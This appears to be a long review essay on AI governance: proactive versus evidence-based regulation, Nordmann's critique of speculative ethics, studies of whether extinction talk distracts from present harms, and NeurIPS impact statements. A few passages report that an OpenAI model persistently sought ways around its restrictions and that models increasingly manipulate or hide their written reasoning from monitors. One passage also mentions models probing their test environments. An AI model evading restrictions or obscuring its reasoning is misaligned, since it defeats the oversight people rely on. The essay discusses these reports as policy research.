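Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits on adoption to be strictest where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in validation the model had partly relied on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why people are slow to adopt complex models in risky fields. It is also an example of learning from deployment in which patients bore the consequences of the tool's mistakes.

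Their evidence on everyday use is weaker. They cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, although it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The data are now two years old, so they don't show how fast use has grown since.

Slow adoption does not protect people from criminals, who can use a new capability without reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. To deal with misuse, they rely on resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

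Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument is that restricting access to AI depends on a single point of control, which will fail. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. But the techniques for building AI are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that tried to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone would need steadily stronger powers, such as approving every new model or banning the publication of weights. Even then, one discovery that made training cheaper could make these controls ineffective.

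Resilience means placing defences at many points. When worms spread through the early internet, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing repairs, and people's access to computers was not restricted. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. In biology, suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which would hinder an attacker whether or not the plan came from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such measures because the measures help whatever AI turns out to be like, while drastic restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do a lot of damage if no such system appeared.

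They accept some precautions. In their account, a government measure is extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. They think voluntary tests before a model's release could be worthwhile, because a delay of a few months gives defenders time to prepare.

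In the terms used so far, resilience is largely proactive, since it means preparing before an attack. It avoids restricting systems based on predictions about what they will do, but it still needs some foresight. For example, only someone who expects biological attacks has a reason to pay for screening DNA orders. Croy likewise objected that Collingridge's advice to keep technologies correctable still requires foresight.

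The approach also assumes that defenders will catch up before attackers do intolerable damage, and that society can recover from any single attack. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the first internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a while, that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk, and that governments have neglected resilience. In slides summarising *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote of preparations for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". But the 2026 essay describes the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming and warns that without heavy investment, policymakers will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures. Defences that nobody has funded are a weak reason to reject restrictions.

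### A high standard of evidence

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and sixteen co-authors proposed that policymakers hold risks to a high standard of evidence when considering "highly committal" policy. The phrase suggests bans and licensing systems, which are hard to remove once officials and companies have organised around them. They also called for research on marginal risk, which is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with other tools. Banning a chatbot that repeats instructions anyone can find in a library, for example, would prevent little harm.

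Most of the same researchers developed the idea a year later in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which argued that policy must help produce evidence as well as follow it. It also argued that when experts disagree about a category of risks, policymakers should look for ways to speed up the research. Stanford HAI's summary, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, adds that governments should help scientists form a consensus, though striking divisions in the field will make this difficult.

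How long governments would have to wait under such a policy depends on what counts as evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound. It counts theory, tests and simulations among these methods, so a government could meet this standard before anyone had been hurt. Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren asked for more when they opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024. They objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, but the most direct evidence of this would exist only after the casualties had occurred.

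Even the more generous standard assumes that good evidence will arrive before the harm becomes unmanageable, and that a mistaken rule would be at least as hard to reverse as the harm done during the wait. Both assumptions are reasonable for a hiring model, because the people it harms can apply elsewhere while researchers gather evidence. They are harder to defend for a harm that spreads quickly or kills many people. Consensus takes time. The United Nations' climate panel, which Bommasani takes as a model, has produced six main reports in 37 years. He acknowledges that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and wants researchers to pursue both aggressively so that governments do not act without them.

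### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". According to the 2026 edition, the dilemma arises because AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks and how to reduce them arrives slowly. The report also warns that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Bommasani considers it the best available summary of evidence for AI policy. He was one of the 96 experts who wrote its first full edition, along with Stephen Casper, an MIT computer scientist who has become a leading critic of the call for high standards of evidence. Bommasani and Casper disagree more about what governments should do while the evidence is poor than about the state of the evidence.

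*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is skewed, so a government that follows it will systematically neglect some risks. The evidence is skewed partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, so other developers could not learn from those decisions.

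Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a language model not to insult a demographic group and easily check the result, but the model may still associate different groups with different qualities in ways that are hard to detect. Casper and colleagues cite a review of harmlessness tests which found that many mostly reflected a model's general capability. They add that most AI researchers come from a narrow part of humanity and so may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India.

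A lack of precedent can mislead people as well. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before breaking apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and the successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. But nine flights are too few to estimate the chance of a rare disaster well. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would occur about 39% of the time.

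Finally, much of the research comes from the industry that rules would restrain. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and note that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had undisclosed industry affiliations. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should know about such interests, but having them does not make the argument wrong. Bommasani thinks a scientific body can manage them with conflict-of-interest rules, as NeurIPS already does when it reviews papers.

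These biases give good reason to doubt that an absence of evidence means an absence of harm, but such biases can also exaggerate a danger. Narayanan and Kapoor, too, complain that researchers study what is easy to measure, but they conclude that this makes AI look more powerful than it is. A model can score in the top 10% on a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. By the same reasoning, a model that answers questions about viruses well may be of little use to someone trying to grow one. Researchers need better evidence to correct errors in either direction.

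### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues want governments to obtain that evidence through regulation. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. For the hiring model, a law against ranking applicants by software would be a substantive rule, and a law requiring the company to test the model for bias and report the results would be a process rule.

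They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules improve that understanding. They list fifteen goals that governments could pursue without first deciding which risks are real. For example, governments could require developers to register their most advanced systems, arrange independent risk assessments, document how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents. The law could also protect employees who expose violations. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had enacted nine of the goals in full and five in part, while Canada and the United Kingdom had achieved only one, a government institute to study AI.

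The requirement to keep records matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against writing down dangers they notice, since opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. If every developer must document its risks, none can protect itself by leaving them unrecorded. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, which no government in their survey allowed.

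Some proposed laws apply only to systems whose training exceeds a certain cost or amount of computing power, and critics object that neither is a good measure of danger. Casper and colleagues agree that a poor measure matters a great deal if the law forbids deployment, but they argue that if the law only requires registration, the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues consider two objections. One is that fifteen requirements would burden developers too heavily. They reply that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones, and that the largest companies have already promised to meet the most demanding requirements, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for those companies but not for smaller ones, which have made no such promises and may not have the staff to meet the requirements. A threshold based on cost would exempt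 most small firms, which gives Casper and colleagues another reason to defend such thresholds.

The other objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules or to lawsuits. They reply that it would do so only by persuading people, and that a democracy should not need protection from knowledge about the products it uses. Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that government powers will grow step by step, but the first step they fear is control over which models companies may release. They support requirements for transparency and auditing.

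The two kinds of rule are less distinct than the argument implies. A rule that requires developers to report safety test results regulates the process, but if they may continue only when an official approves the results, the same test can stop a product. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before training continues combines the two. A government that adopts such a rule has to decide what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive, the question that process rules were meant to postpone.

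### Google DeepMind's middle position

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, combines anticipation with waiting for evidence. Its researchers reject a policy of "observe and mitigate" for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, and argue that developers must prepare for these before they occur. But they postpone work on some risks that would arise only with much stronger systems. They expect no large, sudden jumps in general capability as developers gradually add computing power and research effort, so they expect to have warning of these risks. In the meantime, they monitor for them and leave the larger effort for later.

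The expectation is that progress will be smooth relative to what developers put in, not relative to time. The paper acknowledged that AI systems might take over AI research and speed it up, leaving people very little time to notice problems and react. Suppose a developer needs six months to discover a fault, understand it and fix it. If capability on some scale doubles every year, the newest systems will be 1.4 times as capable by the time the fix is ready. If it doubles every three months, they will be four times as capable. Progress is smooth in both cases, but in the second the fix is for a system that is long out of date.

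Developments in 2025 and 2026 have made the faster case more of a concern. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that models that reason step by step have gone from an internal experiment to carrying out research projects in the three years since OpenAI's first promising results. He attributes most progress to increasing computing power, which fits DeepMind's assumption. But he also expects jumps in capability at least as large in the next few years, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development, and he says that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people who conduct them.

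Pachocki relies partly on internal results that outsiders cannot check, and an AI company may gain from predictions of rapid progress. But his conclusion is less convenient for OpenAI, because he believes no laboratory has solved AI control and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

Gradual progress in capability can also produce sudden changes in behaviour. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while the long-running model often kept looking for a way round it. This greater persistence was enough to cause failures that the company's tests were not designed to find. DeepMind's plan to defer some risks depends on noticing such changes early. One of the main ways to do this is to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less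 and less. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. This is consistent with the assumption that capability grows smoothly with computing power, but it makes the assumption a weaker reason for deferring anything, because a developer also needs time and clear warnings.

### Where the two sides differ

The two sides disagree less than the words "proactive" and "reactive" suggest. OpenAI tests its models before releasing them, Narayanan and Kapoor want defences in place before attacks, and Bommasani and colleagues want governments to seek out evidence of risk. On the other side, Casper and colleagues would postpone some bans until scientists know more, and DeepMind's researchers would leave some dangers for later. Nearly all of them want more information from developers.

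The two sides differ over what a developer should do with a system that has passed every available test but that nobody can show is safe. People who favour learning from deployment would release it to a limited group and watch, because they expect the first serious failure to be small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. Those who favour anticipation would hold it back until the developer has positive evidence of safety, because they think the first failure might be neither. This difference stems from a disagreement about which mistake is harder to undo. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about emergency powers that governments never give up, while Bostrom worries about disasters that leave nobody to correct them.

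Each side could be right about different systems. Developers can learn a good deal from releasing a hiring model to one office, and the harm would be modest for most people, though it may be greater for the applicants. For a model that can look for ways out of its test environment, OpenAI itself now asks for evidence of safety before training continues.

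## The objection that ethics of future technology is speculation

It makes sense to hold a system back until its developer can show it is safe only if there is good reason to think it could be dangerous. The case for a proactive approach depends on researchers being able to find such reasons in advance. Critics of what Nordmann calls speculative ethics doubt that they can, and complain that such work distracts from harms people already suffer.

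### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann (2007) made this criticism in *If and Then*, during the early debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Enthusiasts expected it to produce implants that read thoughts and treatments that end ageing. Nordmann noticed that ethicists who discussed such prospects kept writing sentences that begin with "if" and a possible technology but end with a consequence that people must deal with now, as though the technology were no longer merely possible. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional.

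Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. If doctors could ever stop people from ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. That is true, but it doesn't imply anything about what people should do today. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will deliver immortality soon enough to matter is already complicit in murder, so everyone must support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed. Nordmann quotes the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who sees no distinction between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. But de Grey does not accuse doubters of complicity in that remark, and Nordmann names nobody who does.

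The mistake is easiest to see in terms of probability. If a harm can come only from a certain technology, then

P(harm) = P(technology) × P(harm | technology),

where the last term is the chance of harm if the technology arrives. Suppose the technology has a 10% chance of arriving in the period that matters and a 50% chance of doing harm if it does. The chance of harm is then 5%. A writer who foreshortens the conditional treats the technology as certain and argues as if the chance were 50%.

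Writers seldom do this openly. One way to make a remote technology look close is to extend a trend. In 2002, completely paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain–computer interface at 2 bits a minute, and four years later they had reached 40 bits, or five letters, a minute. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. That depends on what "a similar rate" means. In 2020 the speed would be 173 bits a minute, or about 22 letters, if it kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year, but over a million bits a minute if it kept multiplying by twenty every four years. Nordmann also argues that there is no trend to extend, because a patient who operates a spelling device by concentrating is not transmitting thoughts slowly.

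Nordmann objects to arguments that make a new technology look like old ones. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan describes farming, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend human nature, which would make enhancing human bodies more of the same. Nordmann answers that plumbing helps people get by with the bodies they have. He also accuses Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord of shifting the burden of proof by suggesting that an irrational preference for the status quo may explain much of the opposition to enhancement. On his account, sceptics then have to show that they are unbiased before anyone has shown that the technology is coming.

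Nordmann accepts some concern about the future. He contrasts these debates with the one about global warming. There, people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthroughs, and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting with the ethics of living under water.

### Nordmann's three charges

Nordmann first argues that ethicists are too credulous. Those who accept a promoter's vision as the starting point for debate make the vision more believable, even if they go on to condemn it. They also tend to confuse what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build. Nordmann wants them to ask how credible a promise is before they discuss what would follow from it.

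The charge of wasted attention would hold even if every ethicist were suitably sceptical, because Nordmann's point is that ethical concern is a scarce resource. While ethicists debated machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that alter patients' movements and moods. Switching on this treatment, called deep brain stimulation, can give people with tremors or severe depression a nearly normal life, but it raises the question of who should control the switch. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) restates the charge in reply to the editors of a book on nanoethics, who had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this leaves out the other questions the same people could have studied, such as how remote monitoring will change relations between patients, doctors and hospitals.

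The remaining charge is that the questions themselves are unintelligible. Someone who asks whether enhanced humans would be better than present ones needs a standard for judging them. A fixed human nature could provide one, but the idea is historically implausible. Present values may mean nothing to the people of that future, and imposing them anyway is paternalistic, but declining to judge means giving up on ethics. Nordmann adds that nobody can picture an improved human being as a whole. It is unclear, for example, whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi. Enthusiasts therefore pick out single traits, such as memory or lifespan, and ask for more of each, as an engineer might improve a product.

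This last charge has little force against warnings about dangerous AI, because people don't need new values to judge that it would be bad for a machine to kill them. The charge is stronger against debates about whether a world run by machines could be good, because the participants would have to say whose standards they are using.

Nordmann argues that ethicists would do better to study what is already happening in research, such as who receives funding and how honest the promises are, or to wait for a definite problem. Those who waited with nanotechnology eventually found one in the toxicity of tiny particles. But waiting is reactive, so it runs into the power problem in the Collingridge dilemma.

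He also claims that ethicists who examine current research need not sort better scenarios from worse ones. A critic of research programmes may not need to, but someone deciding whether to fund a precaution has to know which dangers are more likely. Two years later, Nordmann and Rip wrote that ethicists share this difficulty with policymakers and scientists, and called for "reality checks" on predictions.

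### Replies from defenders of foresight

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher whom Nordmann and Rip cite among those who want early reflection, had answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, the debate should focus on how to bring about what is most valuable rather than on speculation. An unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. For example, a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths means 100 expected deaths, while a 90% chance of 50 deaths means 45.

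Roache answers the charge of wasted attention by accepting that attention is scarce and proposing a different rule for allocating it. But the rule requires an estimate of probability, and the charge of credulity is that ethicists do not have a good one. If the true chance in the example were 0.1%, the expected number of deaths would fall to 10 and the priority would change.

Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, gives more weight to this problem. He holds that ethics depends on assumptions about the future, so ethicists must examine how well founded those assumptions are. He would replace speculative nanoethics with what he calls explorative philosophy, which can investigate remote possibilities because it does not present them as pressing moral problems. A related rule appears in an opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School: the more someone has to speculate about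 a technology's features, the more the inquiry should stay theoretical. By this rule, an ethicist could use an imaginary conscious robot to clarify what makes suffering bad, but not to advise a legislature.

In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) objects that Nordmann thinks of anticipation too narrowly, as preparation based on knowledge of what may come. Besides prediction and exploration, Urueña distinguishes a strategic approach and a critical-hermeneutic one. In the strategic approach, people choose an outcome to reach or avoid and plan accordingly. In the critical-hermeneutic approach, they examine the image of the future itself. People taking this second approach to a hiring model would ask who promises fair automated hiring and what those people take for granted. Urueña thinks Nordmann's criticisms show the need for this approach.

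He is probably right, though his reply closely resembles the "vision assessment" that Nordmann recommended. It also gives up the estimates of likelihood that the case for a proactive approach needs. Without them, people who explore possible futures can notice a danger that others have missed, but they cannot show that it justifies an expensive precaution.

In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) admits that past speculation about technology has often been "way off the mark", but he still uses prediction and describes two ways to cope with this problem. Under the generic approach, ethicists discuss only features that nearly every application will share. For example, engineers knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, whatever the reactor design. Under the forecasting approach, ethicists also examine products and uses that do not yet exist, which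 lets them find more problems but makes them depend on forecasts.

Brey prefers forecasting, and he uses different sources for his three levels of analysis. For the technology as a whole, he would ask engineers. For products and their uses, he would draw on existing forecasts, expert surveys and discussions among experts, and even ideas from science fiction if experts then checked their plausibility. Ideally, this would produce a list of likely products and applications, with dates. Ethicists then translate each value into conditions they can check. For example, if privacy means the right to control access to information about oneself, they ask whether people would still have that control under the expected system.

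This is the most practical of the replies, but its value depends on the quality of the forecasts. Brey faults ETICA, a European project, for drawing on government reports, company visions and journal articles, most of which were not based on proper forecasting methods. If better methods also predict little, his approach would lose most of its analysis of products and uses. Its generic analysis would still hold, including the warning that any model trained on past decisions may copy their bias. However, Brey warns that generic problems may matter less than specific ones, just as the problems common to all nuclear technology matter less than nuclear weapons.

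### The test applied to two arguments about AI

One of Nordmann's own examples concerns AI. He attributes to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others the argument that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, lawmakers need to adjust criminal codes to hold machines responsible. This argument commits the fault because it presents the duty to change the law as unconditional, although that duty depends on a development the argument only supposes. The argument also skips a step, because a machine could act with little supervision while its owner or maker remained responsible for what it did.

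Nordmann makes the same accusation against Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that it would be a big assumption that human-level AI will not exist by 2050. Nordmann reads this as inferring from uncertainty that the outcomes are equally probable, but Bostrom concluded only that it is important to consider the possibility. Bostrom's reasoning is still weak, because the lack of proof that something is impossible would be a reason to consider almost anything.

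In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The disaster need not be likely for this argument to hold, as long as its probability is not negligible.

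Price relies on experts for this. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. That figure assumes human-level AI arrives. If it had a 50% chance of arriving in the relevant period, the overall chance would be 2.5%. Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A chance of 2.5% is 250,000 times higher. A single flight is hardly comparable to the whole future of AI, but the gap is so large that even a big error in the survey would not close it.

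Someone who shares Nordmann's doubts could still question how much the experts know. Price compares them to the engineers who warned that cold could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail, but those engineers had designed the seals and had data on them, while AI researchers are judging machines that nobody has built. Price replies that risk managers always work with rough and disputed probabilities, so the difference is one of degree. That argument justifies taking the warnings seriously and funding research, but not necessarily an expensive precaution.

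### When the hypothetical system arrives

Some of the greater machine agency that was hypothetical when Nordmann wrote in 2007 now exists. People use programs that converse, write software and work for long periods without supervision, and OpenAI's long-running model kept looking for ways around its restrictions.

This shows that a judgement about what is incredible can go out of date within a couple of decades. Ethicists who had refused to discuss such machines until they appeared would have started work when millions of people were already using them. But the argument about criminal codes is still flawed, even now that the technology has arrived. More capable machines make it more urgent to decide who is responsible for what they do, but it does not follow that the machines themselves are responsible.

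The existence of some systems once dismissed as fantasy does not show that other imagined systems are coming. Suppose critics dismissed a hundred technologies as fantasy and five of them now exist. The critics were wrong about those five, but a person who had believed in all hundred would have been wrong about the other 95. Evidence from existing systems also supports some predictions better than others. Programs that work alone for hours are a good reason to expect programs that work alone for days, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a machine could ever suffer.

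### Whether talk of extinction lowers concern about present harms

The charge of wasted attention is partly an empirical claim, because it implies that people would give more attention to present harms if they heard less about future ones. Several of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried about something like this. One observed that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Price sees no reason why people should not care about both present and future harms, although he grants that time and money are finite.

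Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ only in subject.

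Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted *p*-value |
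|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05, and they adjust *p*-values upwards when they run many tests, since some results will look significant by luck. Only one result in the table, an increase in concern, clearly meets this standard. The fall of 0.42 in the second study narrowly misses the standard. It would have supported the charge, but the larger third study did not reproduce it.

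Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further and called the claim about distraction simply untrue. The experiments do not justify going that far, because they measured concern after a few headlines, while Nordmann was writing about years of work by ethicists. A participant can also rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, but a legislator who spends an afternoon on one bill cannot spend it on another.

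Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that the public has been distracted. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, warnings of extinction have not captured much public attention, though they could still have distracted researchers and officials.

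### Where the grants and policy documents go

Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, looked for an imbalance in research itself. They compared publications on the rights and moral status of robots with publications on reducing algorithmic bias, and counted the grants and policy documents linked to each:

| | Robot rights and moral status | Algorithmic bias |
|---|---|---|
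| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Separate grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Grants per publication | 0.143 | 0.434 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

Work on bias has about three times as many grants per publication as work on speculative questions, and more than seven times as many policy documents. Karthikeyan and Boudourides interpret this as a "blind spot", because scholars write about as much on speculative questions as on documented harms, while funders and governments focus far more on documented harms.

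The figures do not fit the complaint well. If speculation were drawing resources away from present harms, one would expect work on bias to have less money and less influence on policy than speculative work, but it has more of both. Elsewhere in the article, Karthikeyan and Boudourides describe research on harms to people as comparatively underfunded, which is hard to reconcile with their count. The gap in grants may partly reflect costs, since a philosopher can write about the moral status of robots without a laboratory or a data set.

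They say that their analysis does not show that attention to speculative ethics displaces research on algorithmic harm. The analysis also has little bearing on existential risk, because someone can fear that AI could kill everyone without caring whether robots have rights. A better test would follow particular funders, journals or legislatures over time and check whether their work on present harms shrank when they took up future harms, compared with similar bodies that did not take them up.

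## How well researchers have foreseen harms

The dispute over speculative ethics was largely about whether anyone can foresee what a technology will do to people. There is now some direct evidence, because since 2020 a conference, a university and several teams of tool designers have asked AI researchers and developers to write down the harms they expect. Enough time has also passed to compare a few older warnings with what happened.

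The case for a proactive approach depends on warnings that are specific and accurate enough to act on. Most of the studies instead measure whether people think about harm when asked to, which is easier.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both good and bad. They gave authors little guidance. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper because of its statement alone.

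*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and the shortest were just "Not applicable". Authors opted out like this in about 10% of papers, which they could do if they foresaw no particular application. The rate was 25% for papers on theory and 2% for papers on applications.

Ashurst and colleagues counted words to compare how much attention authors gave to good and bad effects. The average statement had 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative", and about twice as many words for strengths as for limitations. They call this a crude measure. An author who mentions a use in healthcare probably regards it as a benefit, even without using any of the listed words, so the real tilt towards benefits may be larger.

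Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted them by subject. Their counts include good effects as well as bad ones:

| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
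| Environment | 10% |
| Work and employment | 6.3% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

Efficiency was the most common of these subjects, and authors often treated it as good in itself without explaining who would benefit. In 64% of the statements, they named a group or field that the work might affect. Only 10% mentioned when the effects might appear, and these usually only distinguished immediate from long-term effects. Few of the statements can therefore be checked as forecasts, because most give no date and many describe no definite event.

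Some warnings were specific. Researchers who designed a planning algorithm for community health workers warned that it could encourage automated calls and texts that would displace the workers. A health service could act on that warning, for example by deciding in advance which visits the workers must continue to make. Another team noted that any method of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might have military uses. Because that applies to the whole field, it gives no one a reason to change the team's particular design.

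Nanayakkara and colleagues conclude that most researchers wrote their statements near the end of their research, partly because the conference announced the requirement when much of the work was well advanced. In a survey of 50 researchers that both teams cite, most had spent less than two hours on theirs. Nothing depended on what the statements said, either, so they are poor evidence of how well researchers can foresee harm.

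The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model whose successors later powered ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. This is a single case, but it suggests that researchers can put much more effort into foreseeing harm when they expect their work to matter.

### The checklist that replaced the statements

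NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021. Its organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and introduced a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they discussed possible negative effects on society.

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist for this year's conference. Authors may discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper and need no separate section on impact, but the discussion must fit within the page limit, so it competes with the results for space. Answering "no" to a question is usually not a ground for rejection. Reviewers may flag a paper that seems to violate the conference's code of ethics, which covers dangers such as discrimination, surveillance and security flaws. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper but cannot reject it, though the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

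Under the rules, reviewers should reward authors who are open about possible harms, but an author who identifies a serious one mostly gives reviewers something to worry about. Interviews suggest that the problem extends beyond one conference. In *That's Important, but...*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) spoke to 20 computer scientists, who generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. The main obstacles were the lack of a formal process and the pressure to publish quickly. Because these obstacles discourage researchers from trying, the interviews don't show how well computer scientists would foresee harms if they had the time and a reason to make the effort.

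### Review before funding

Research funders could give researchers a reason to anticipate harm, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) finds that funders tend to ask about public benefit and societal needs in their application forms, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. One exception was a British research council that experimented with asking nanoscientists to submit a register of risks with their applications.

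University ethics boards in the United States protect people who take part in research, but under federal rules they are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the research discovers. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the Ethics and Society Review, which Stanford University created to address these wider risks. Applicants to a large AI funding programme attach a short statement of the main risks their project poses to society and how its design will reduce them. After the programme judges scientific merit, a panel from fields such as anthropology, medicine, philosophy and computer science reads the proposals that the programme wants to fund. The panel can raise further risks, suggest collaborators and ask for changes, and the programme releases the money only when the researchers have completed the process.

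Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a system that learns how to keep students from dropping out. It might focus on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most at risk. The researchers building it could recruit a specialist in inclusive education and test whether the system works equally well for different groups. Both changes are easy to make while the project is still being planned.

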